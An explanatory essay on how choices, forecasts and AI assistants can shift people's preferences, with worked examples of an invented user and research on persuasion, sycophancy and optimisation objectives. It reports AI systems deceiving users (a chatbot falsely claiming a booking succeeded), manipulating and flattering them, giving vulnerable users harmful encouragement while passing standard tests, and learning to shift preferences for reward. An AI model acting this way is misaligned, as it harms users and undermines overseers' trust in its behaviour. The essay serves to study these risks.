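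The effect of a choice can spread to things the person did not choose. Hornsby and Love asked people to choose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether they liked cats or dogs. When the chosen candidate later revealed a view on a subject such as abortion, people became more likely to agree with it, whether it was left-wing or right-wing. In their model, a person's taste is a point in a space of attributes, and each choice moves the point towards the attributes that set the chosen option apart from the rejected one. Choosing the car might therefore have made Nadia value privacy or speed more in general, so that she also takes more taxis. However, people in the study may instead have trusted a candidate they thought resembled them, which would be social influence.

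These experiments give strong evidence that choices can affect preferences, but they show less clearly why. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses what to conclude from a large, unsuccessful attempt to repeat another classic experiment on cognitive dissonance. An assistant can take the effect of a choice into account without assuming that dissonance caused it.

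### Justifying a past choice

Economists have tried to describe these changes precisely enough to predict them. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, imagine someone who wants a good result but also wants their past choices to look right. This person chooses what to do now, and also chooses a rationale, meaning a set of tastes they could plausibly claim to have. They choose both to maximise

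(1 − γ) × u + γ × (v − v\*)

Here u is the value of the result according to the person's real tastes, and v is its value according to the rationale. The highest value the person could have achieved according to that rationale, had they known from the start how things would turn out, is v\*. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about justifying themselves. The second part of the formula is never above zero, and it equals zero when the rationale makes everything they did look like the best they could have done.

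In the main example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a distant basketball game, and on the day there is a snowstorm. In units where a dollar is worth 1 to him, the game is worth 180 and driving through the snow is worth −200. If he stays at home, he ends up at −100, and no rationale can justify buying the ticket. If he goes, he ends up at 180 − 200 − 100 = −120, but he can tell himself that the game is worth at least 300 to him, which would justify both the ticket and the drive. The score for going is therefore −120 × (1 − γ), which is better than −100 if γ is more than one sixth.

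If the ticket had been free, Bob would have stayed at home, even if he had lost $100 on an unexpected bill, because he would have had no mistake to justify. He also would not throw away another $20 on a bad financial contract just because he had paid $100 for it, since no plausible taste makes losing $120 better than losing $100. Explaining Bob's behaviour as justifying a past choice therefore has an advantage over the simple idea that people hate waste, which would predict that he persists with the contract as he did with the ticket. But the evidence that people persist with failing plans because they feel responsible for them is mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for a well-known 1976 result.

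The theory makes it important to know what Nadia turned down. If her employer had assigned her a car, she would have had no decision to defend, although she might still have come to like driving because she expected to do it. If she chose the car over a travel allowance that would have served her better, she has a reason to exaggerate how much she enjoys driving. She also has a reason to renew the lease, because giving up the car would mean admitting the mistake.

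Eyster and colleagues also prove that an observer who saw a person's choices in enough different situations could work out both the person's real tastes and the rationales available to them. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, because the observer also has to assume that the person chooses by this formula, which is a large normative assumption.

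### Choosing an outlook

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, go further and treat preferences as something people choose. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that determine how they judge their experiences. When deciding whether to adopt a new one, they judge the life it would lead to partly by the worldview they have now and partly by the one they would have then. In the simplest case, this comes to

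score = f × (value by the new worldview) + (1 − f) × (value by the present one)

The weight f measures "mindset flexibility". If f is 0, a person judges every possible future by their present tastes, and if f is 1, they consider only how satisfied they would be after the change.

Suppose Nadia could see commuting as a keen cyclist or as a contented driver, with these invented values:

| | Cycling with a path | Cycling without a path | Driving |
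|---|---|---|---|
| As a cyclist | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| As a driver | 3 | 1 | 8 |

While she expects the path, she remains a cyclist, because driving can never score more than 8. After the city cancels it, remaining a cyclist scores 4, while becoming a driver scores 8f + 2(1 − f), so she changes if f is more than one third. If the city later builds the path after all, going back to cycling scores 9f + 3(1 − f), which beats 8 only if f is more than five sixths. If her flexibility is between those two figures, she becomes a driver when the path is cancelled and remains one after it is built.

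Less flexible people keep their outlook even when their circumstances mean it makes them worse off. Bernheim and colleagues prove that this holds for many worldviews once flexibility is low enough. An assistant could therefore see two people lose the same path and only one of them stop wanting it. The theory also relies on comparing a cyclist's 9 with a driver's 8 on a single scale. Nadia may be able to do this from memory, but an observer would find the comparison very hard to measure.

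### Whether such changes can be rational

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that justifying past actions is useful on the whole, though it can sound irrational to want something because it is coming or because one has already picked it. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms rather than from reasoning, and these often contain good information. An infant who pulls back from a drop by instinct does not yet believe that heights are dangerous. By inventing a reason for the action and then accepting it, the infant acquires that true belief and a useful desire to avoid heights.

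The argument depends on what caused the action. Cushman gives the example of someone who wants a cookie, believes the cookies are in the kitchen and walks into the living room by mistake. If this person then decides that they never wanted a cookie, they make a second error. The experiment with hidden holiday destinations is similar, because the researchers assigned the destinations at random and there was nothing to learn from them. Cushman accepts that rationalisation can fail in particular cases and claims only that it helps on average.

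By this standard, Nadia's new liking for driving is more reasonable if she took the car because of a well-founded unease about traffic that she could not have explained than if she ticked the first box on her employer's form. Cushman's argument also does not cover the students Kay and colleagues studied, who had done nothing they could learn from.

Adjusting to an unavoidable outcome needs a different defence. It can spare a person useless regret and free them to pursue something they can get. In Bernheim and colleagues' model, such a change is rational for anyone who gives enough weight to how they will feel afterwards. But this defence works only if the outcome is unavoidable. The participants who thought they had failed a practice test played down a success that was within their reach, and Scientific American notes that people who do this too early may miss the chance to try again. Before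 treating Nadia's contentment as sensible, the assistant should find out whether the path is really gone and whether she knows of any other safe route.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that tells people what will happen can start these changes. Kay and colleagues suggest that published opinion polls may lead people to begin adapting to the expected winner before anyone has voted. A personal assistant makes forecasts all the time, often without labeling them as such. It may fill in next year's calendar with driving times, or tell Nadia that her lease will renew as usual.

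Suppose Nadia's preference for driving over cycling is 4p − 2, where p is how likely she thinks it is that she will be driving next year. If the assistant persuades her that p is 0.9, her preference is 1.6 and she drives. If it persuades her that p is 0.1, her preference is −1.6 and she cycles. Either way, the assistant's forecast would turn out to be right. Nadia would also say that this was what she wanted, and if the assistant learned from her answer, it would make the same forecast next year with more confidence.

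Accurate forecasts are therefore no evidence that the assistant has understood her. It could ask what she wants before it predicts anything, and describe both options as open for as long as they are. It could also tell some users, chosen at random, that the lease is settled and tell others that it is undecided, then compare what they say they want. Users should agree to this first. But rewarding the assistant for accurate predictions gives it a reason to avoid these steps, because making driving look certain is one way to make the prediction come true.

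## When the AI system itself changes the preference

An assistant can change what Nadia wants without making any forecasts. It may suggest a podcast for the drive every morning, agree with her whenever she complains about the rain, or draft her email thanking her employer for the car. If she comes to like driving more as a result, the assistant has helped produce the preference it then learns from. Researchers have begun to measure the size of such effects in real people, and theorists have worked out when training would reward a system for causing them.

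### Choosing whom to confide in

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI about something personal makes people more likely to do so again. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their preference, to exchange messages for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of the 529 people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of the 415 who had talked to a human.

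Most of this gap came from people moving away from the AI after talking to a human. Among those who talked to a human, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62 per cent before the conversation to 45.5 per cent after it. On average, they had found the stranger much less judgemental than they expected. Among those who talked to an AI, the share hardly changed from about 68 per cent.

Participants may have been learning about the options and discovering what they liked, as players did in the game with fictional fruits, rather than changing their tastes. Those who talked to the AI also rated it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had before.

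To see what happens over a longer period, the researchers ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (People could choose both.) The researchers had assigned the topics at random, and the change depended heavily on them:

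| Daily topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything the person liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how preferences would have changed without it. It does give good evidence that personal conversations shifted preferences more than impersonal ones. The groups started at different levels by chance, but chance differences usually shrink when researchers measure again, and these differences grew.

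The results are based on what people said they would choose, not on whom they turned to in real life. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained after many dropped out or used the chatbot too little to count. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI at the end. That might be because validation is persuasive, or because people who were already starting to like the chatbot told it more about their feelings.

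### Arguments and drafts

Larger experiments have tested deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to change their minds. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions about 3 percentage points further than a written message from the same model, a 41 per cent larger effect. For the newer GPT-4.5, the effect was 52 per cent larger. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour.

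These participants were paying attention to an argument, whereas an everyday assistant would more often influence people in passing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this kind of influence with universal basic income, chosen because it could come up naturally in many conversations. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed how people would vote on the proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance. A single open conversation changed the estimated vote by 21 points. It also moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as the covert treatment did.

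Part of that difference may be due to timing, since the survey measured the effect of the open conversation soon after it ended. But if that effect faded to 40 per cent of its original size, as GPT-4o's did in a month, it would still be about four times as large as the effect of eight weeks of hints. Nadia's assistant might therefore change her mind more in one frank talk about the lease than in months of cheerful remarks about traffic. The covert system was following a prompt, though. A system that learned from each user's reactions which remarks worked might have a larger effect, and people may hold their political views more firmly than their views on commuting. People can also change their opinion of a policy because they have new information, which would be a change in belief rather than taste.

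An AI's influence is harder to notice when it helps someone write than when it argues with them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which writing with AI changed both the views people expressed and the opinions they held afterwards. To find out how, the researchers interviewed 19 people and traced the ideas in 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often began reading the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own thoughts, and then elaborated on those suggestions. They didn't notice any influence, and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

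Even when the writer's opinion stays the same, an AI-written draft can misrepresent it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people wrote a paragraph on a political proposition and then edited an AI's version until it reflected their view. Readers who did not know which was which formed systematically different impressions from the two versions. An assistant that drafts Nadia's email about the car should not record the email as a statement of her preferences, since some of the enthusiasm in it may be the assistant's wording, which she left in because it sounded fine.

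### Flattery

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call a system sycophantic if it flatters users or affirms their views regardless of merit. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophancy made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more inclined to depend on the AI. The paper describes two experiments on disputes between people, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

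*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI for weeks. They felt good during the conversations, but they became no humbler about their own opinions and no closer to the people in their lives. Given a choice, most participants picked the sycophantic AI over a more balanced one because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Telling people about the problem may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three different labels and found that they changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

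Some evidence points the other way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who consulted an ordinary chatbot made more similar choices on average, and more accurate ones where there was a right answer, even though the chatbot was measurably sycophantic. Making it more sycophantic weakened the convergence but didn't reverse it. The information in its answers seems to have outweighed the flattery. That is reassuring for questions of fact, but convergence is less obviously good for questions of taste, where coming to want the same thing doesn't make people more accurate.

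### What real conversations reveal

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. In a typical case of the second kind, a user repeatedly asked whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable and adopted the chatbot's verdict that the partner was "toxic".

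For each kind of distortion, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations on personal subjects, appearing in about 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle. The researchers then searched for signs that distortion had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no confirmed case of distorted value judgements.

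This is weak evidence that there were none. The method could confirm a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. Users who regretted a decision a week later had no particular reason to tell the chatbot, and the researchers would have missed it if they did, because they examined each conversation separately. The method would also miss the change that matters here, because people regret a judgement when it conflicts with values they still hold. Someone whose values had shifted completely to match the chatbot's verdict would express no regret.

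The zero applies only to that week. Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. These seem to include some cases, because the paper reports that users rated them poorly, as one would expect of people who had noticed a problem. But conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, realised or not, received more approval than average. If developers train a system on such ratings, they may reward it for the conversations most likely to change people in ways those people would not want.

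### What counts as an influence incentive

A system can influence people without any incentive to do so, just as a road sign can. To define an influence incentive, Carroll and colleagues first ask how a person's preferences would develop if the system always did nothing. There are usually many possible paths, some likelier than others. The system influences the person if its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, changes those probabilities:

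P(path of preferences | the system's policy) ≠ P(path of preferences | doing nothing)

Under this definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every policy that scores best on it changes the probabilities.

Influence here means changing the path Nadia would have followed without the assistant, even if that means keeping her as she was. If her colleagues, the car and the cancelled cycle path would have made her a driver anyway, an assistant that let this happen did not influence her, but one that kept her cycling with daily encouragement did. The definition covers good influence as well as bad, so a tutor who gives a child a love of reading counts. It also covers side effects, such as when a system's highest-scoring actions happen to shift someone's tastes even though nothing in its training refers to tastes.

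It is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. A news feed has to show something, and in one example Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. For Nadia, the baseline could be having no assistant, or having one that books whatever she asks for and never makes a suggestion. The same assistant might count as influencing her under one baseline but not the other. The ChatGPT trial is an example of the practical difficulty, because measuring ChatGPT's total effect would have required a group that went without it.

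### Why influence can pay

Carroll and colleagues show how the incentive arises with an imaginary user called Bob. At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates seeing them at +100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his old self. Suppose also that his old self rates inaction at 10, as in a mathematically identical example in the same paper.

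The system's objective is to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, with each step scored by the preferences he has at that step. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement from clicks are trained in a similar way, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

| Steps the system plans for | Total from always showing conspiracy theories | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
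| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he gives higher scores once he has become one. This can happen without anyone programming the system to spread conspiracy theories or to care what Bob believes.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is predictable and can't be undone. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. This holds even if causing the change lowers the score at first, because that loss happens only once and the gain continues for the rest of the period the system plans over.

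Nadia's case could work the same way. Suppose she rates her assistant's help at 6 points a month while she cycles, because it often can't find her a safe route, and would rate it at 8 if she were happy to drive. Talking her out of cycling would annoy her enough to take 10 points off the total. Over H months, changing her preference earns 8H − 10 points and leaving it alone earns 6H, so changing it earns more if H is greater than five. If the developer scored the assistant over three months, it would leave her preference alone. Over a year-long lease, it would earn 86 points by making her a contented driver and 72 by helping her to cycle. The assistant would not need any connection with a car company to favor driving, because drivers in this example are easier to please.

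Even if the scores are right, they show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale and adding them up over time makes sense. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The present Bob could object more strongly, but even if he scored the first exposure at −1,000, influencing him would still produce a higher total from the thirteenth step onward. To prevent this, he would have to raise his objection in line with the length of the plan, and the converted Bob could respond by inflating his own scores. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a contest would never settle.

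The arithmetic doesn't show that the influence is bad, either. Another example uses the same numbers and replaces Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would approve of influencing Diana and not Bob.

### Shorter plans do not solve the problem

The table suggests training systems to plan only one or two steps ahead, which would protect Bob. But Carroll and colleagues describe another case, in which a short planning horizon causes the harm. A user who trusts a news feed will click on a sensational headline, find little behind it and trust the feed less. Suppose a trusting user's response is worth 5 for ordinary news and 8 for clickbait, but after any clickbait the user's response to everything the feed shows is worth only 1.

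| Steps the system plans for | Total from clickbait at the first step | Total from ordinary news throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 25 |

These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the paper. A system that plans only for the next click chooses clickbait and leaves the user disillusioned. One that looks further ahead scores better by preserving the user's trust. But if it plans for a score that stops counting after five steps, its best plan is to show news four times and then clickbait, for a total of 28. A system that replans at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, never reaches that last step, so it keeps showing news.

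According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons. But a site that plans over months may learn to raise its score by making people addicted, which a system optimizing only for the next click could not learn. A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence and gives the system more time to make up for an early loss in score, but it also takes delayed harm into account if that harm eventually lowers the score. The incentive to influence people can therefore appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one example from the paper's appendix, influence has a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, while inaction earns 1 a step. Influence is the best policy for a system that plans over 6 to 15 steps, but not for one that plans over 5 or 16.

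So a developer can't choose a safe horizon without knowing which kinds of influence are possible and when their downsides appear. No single horizon is likely to be right for Nadia's assistant. Quickly agreeing with her complaints may bring a reward within one conversation, while changing how she likes to travel may bring one only over a year.

### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers tested these predictions on simulated users before there was much evidence from real people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and three colleagues trained recommender systems on simulated users whose preferences responded to what they saw. They trained one system only to satisfy users and another with a penalty for shifting the users' preferences, then scored each system's recommendations by different versions of those preferences.

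| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the system had produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users of the unpenalised system would have appeared satisfied, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by what those users had wanted at the start. The penalised system was bound to do better by the standards the penalty was meant to protect, so the more useful finding is that the penalty lowered satisfaction by only about 2 points. However, the researchers had written the rules by which these users' tastes changed. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether recommender systems in real use discover such strategies.

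Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did something similar with chatbots. They took a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use in users who wanted encouragement and told others it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

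The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy conversations vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because they seldom resembled the conversations in which it behaved harmfully.

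Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the trained model then stopped lying about its failures and started discouraging users from making the trip.

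Most of these behaviours exploited what users already wanted without changing it. The closest to preference change occurred with users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated its later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic. They also rewarded the model over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

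### After the simulations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Early trials had suggested that users liked the new version. The episode shows how a developer can accidentally reward flattery and still get encouraging results, but it does not show that ChatGPT had learned to change anyone's preferences.

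Later evidence on how strong the pressure is has been mixed. Sharma and colleagues took 360 invented conversations in which a user invited the chatbot to take over a judgement or decision. They generated up to 32 replies to each and had a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. The reward model was therefore less dangerous than raw user ratings would be, but it offered little protection. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found little sign that users' choices or market forces push developers towards more harmful sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with the majority who picked the sycophantic AI for their personal dilemmas, unless people want different things from an adviser and a confidant.

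The developer of Nadia's assistant could remove some of the assistant's incentive by not rewarding it for how content she is with her commute. Scoring it only by her original preferences would remove the reward for making her easier to please, but could lead it to hold her to tastes she has outgrown. The developer could also test the assistant's unprompted remarks about travel in the same way as its forecasts, by switching the remarks off for a random half of the users who agree to take part and comparing the two halves after six months. This would show the effect on the average user, but not whether Nadia would still be cycling without the remarks.

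## Choosing which of a person's successive preferences to serve

An assistant that never influenced anyone would still have to decide which of a person's preferences to act on. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and help her order fast food. The assistant can know exactly what Alice wanted then and what she wants now, and still not know whether to place the order. Nadia's assistant has the same problem once it has established that her earlier preference for cycling and her current preference for driving are both real.

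### A model in which the reward function changes

Engineers usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues instead use a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers everything about the person that affects how they judge an outcome, including their tastes, beliefs and moods. An action can change θ as well as the world, whereas θ stayed fixed in the assistance game.

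In this model, any version of the person can score any step of a plan, including steps that a different version will live through. Nadia the cyclist can score driving to work next October, even if by then she will enjoy it. Let R(θ, t) be the score that the person in state θ gives to step t, and V(θ, plan) the total of those scores over the plan.

A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single plan has the highest V for every θ the person could reach. When every version of the person ranks the same plan first, the designer can choose that plan, but in an ambiguous situation the designer has to decide which versions' scores count. Carroll and colleagues prove that after this decision the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function.

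### Nadia's year in numbers

Go back to the day when Nadia's employer offered her the car and she still preferred to cycle. Suppose her assistant must accept or decline a one-year lease on her behalf. If it declines, or does nothing, she cycles all year and her taste stays the same. If it accepts, she drives all year, and after the third month she comes to prefer driving. These are invented values for one month of each:

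| | Cycling | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| To Nadia as a cyclist | 5 | 2 |
| To Nadia as a driver | 3 | 7 |

Over twelve months, the cyclist would score cycling at 60 and driving at 24, while the driver would score cycling at 36 and driving at 84. They rank the two plans differently, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could use to settle such cases.

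### Letting the later person judge

Under the real-time objective, the person judges each step as they are when they live through it:

sum over all steps of R(θ_t, t)

Here θ_t is the person's state at step t. It seems fair to judge each month by the preferences the person has while living through it. For the car, this gives 3 × 2 + 9 × 7 = 69, against 60 for cycling, so the assistant accepts the lease even though Nadia objects at the time. The same objective rewarded turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

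Real-time scoring can even go against what every version of a person prefers. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, someone rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate everything 20 points higher, so being left alone is now worth 25 and being influenced 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. Real-time scoring still favors influence, because over three steps, leaving them alone scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

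The final objective gives the whole decision to the person who exists at the end, in state θ_H:

sum over all steps of R(θ_H, t)

Serving a person's final preferences is appealing because people often understand their lives better looking back. Nadia would score the year at 84 if she took the car and ended the year as a driver, and at 60 if she didn't and ended it as a cyclist, so the assistant accepts the car. But the final Nadia approves of whichever year she had. As a driver she would have scored a year of cycling at only 36, and as a cyclist she would have scored a year of driving at 24, so her approval is no evidence that the assistant chose well. Under this objective, even a single exposure to conspiracy theories is worth recommending to Bob, because the converted Bob scores it at 100 in hindsight.

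Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) gives a harsher case. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child so much that she would not exchange that child for any other. She would then be glad of her decision, but that would not make it a good one. A person can also end up regretting whichever option she chooses. Pettigrew imagines Cheragh, who will regret not writing her novel if she never writes it, but will also regret writing it if she does, because her literary standards will have risen above it.

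The final objective matters in practice because ordinary RLHF resembles it. Annotators compare replies after reading them, so if flattery or a confident tone shifts their preferences in a reply's favor, that reply is rated higher.

### Letting one fixed version judge

The initial objective uses only the person's preferences at the start:

sum over all steps of R(θ_0, t)

It gives cycling 60 and the car 24, so the assistant declines. The idea is that an assistant has nothing to gain from changing Nadia's later wants if those wants never enter its score. A developer does something similar by learning a user's preferences once and then training a system on long simulated conversations to satisfy them.

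One danger is lock-in, where a system keeps people's preferences as they were when it learned them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because the chatbot may already have kept him from changing his mind.

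They also analyze a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot run a kitchen. The player at first cares only about serving plates of soup, but each onion they deliver makes them like delivering onions more. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to block their way to the onions, even when one delivery would raise the team's score, because a player who starts delivering onions will serve fewer plates. A robot with the real-time objective would instead block the plates until the player started delivering onions, because each dish needs three onions and delivering them therefore offers more chances for enjoyment than serving plates.

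Serving a person's initial preferences can also change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life and score it at −10 at every step. Under the initial objective, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him one, because only his original preferences count, even though they change completely.

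The trouble is that the life Derek wants would change him. The same thing happens on a smaller scale to a man in another of their examples. He drinks one unit of water a day, would like to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant that serves this wish will make him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original standards, but it is −5 by his new ones because he is worried and still missing his target.

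The final objective works no better in Derek's case. The best plan under it makes him a poet until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he is ambitious again by the end and judges the whole plan a success.

A designer who thinks that neither the first nor the last version of a person is the right judge can choose another. The privileged objective scores everything by one chosen state, θ*:

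sum over all steps of R(θ*, t)

The assistant declines the car by 60 to 24 if the designer privileges the cyclist's preferences, and accepts it by 84 to 36 if the designer privileges the driver's. The formula is harmless if the designer chooses correctly, but it includes no method for choosing. Some proposals privilege a version of the person who never exists and so can't be consulted. For example, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Even a well-chosen θ* can lead to a case like Derek's, in which satisfying it means turning the person into someone else.

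### Trying to take the assistant's influence out

Three of the objectives try to stop the assistant from benefiting from changes it causes. The natural-shifts objective uses the preferences that the person would have had without the assistant:

sum over all steps and all θ of P(θ_t = θ | doing nothing) × R(θ, t)

People's preferences change even without an assistant's influence, and this objective allows for that instead of holding people to their initial preferences. If Nadia would have remained a cyclist, it gives the same result as the initial objective, with cycling beating the car by 60 to 24. But suppose her colleagues would have made her a driver after three months whatever the assistant did. Then cycling scores 3 × 5 + 9 × 3 = 42 and the car scores 69. If the two cases are equally likely, cycling wins by 51 to 46.5. The assistant's decision therefore depends on its estimate of how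 her preferences would have changed without its influence.

The natural path may also be a poor one. An assistant that follows it does not help people improve on the preferences they would have had anyway. It would still push Derek into poetry, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition.

The constrained real-time objective goes further. It adds up real-time scores, but allows only plans that do not influence the person:

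maximise the sum of R(θ_t, t), subject to P(path of θ | plan) = P(path of θ | doing nothing)

This rules out the car for Nadia, unless she would have become a driver at the same time anyway. It also leaves Derek alone. But nearly everything an assistant does for someone over a year has some effect on what they like, and a tutor or therapist could not do their job under this rule. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, the only plan the constraint allows is to do nothing.

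The myopic objective makes the system consider only the current step:

R(θ_t, t) for the present t alone

In the first month, cycling is worth 5 to Nadia and driving 2, so a myopic assistant declines the car. But if her employer offered a perk that made driving worth 6 to her as a cyclist for the first three months, the assistant would accept, and Nadia would become a driver without the assistant having weighed that change for or against the plan. Clickbait works the same way, and the assistant would also start Derek towards becoming a poet.

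It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, but based on how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a developer keeps retraining such a predictor on the behaviour of users of its latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up acting like one that plans ahead. A developer might therefore believe that a system is myopic when its training data have already made it account for the user's future behaviour.

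### Requiring every version to agree

The last objective allows influence if nobody loses by it. An action must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person:

V(θ, plan) ≥ V(θ, doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach

Among the plans that pass, the designer picks one that no other passing plan beats. One plan beats another if it is at least as good for every version of the person and better for at least one. The car would be better for her as a driver (84 against 36) but worse for her as a cyclist (24 against 60), so the assistant declines. It could still get her an electric bicycle if that were worth 6 a month to her as a cyclist and 4 as a driver, since both figures are higher than those for her ordinary bicycle.

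Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule's appeal with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Persuading Taylor to pursue either career would produce someone glad to have chosen it. All the possible Taylors agree that remaining stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career, but the rule does not settle which.

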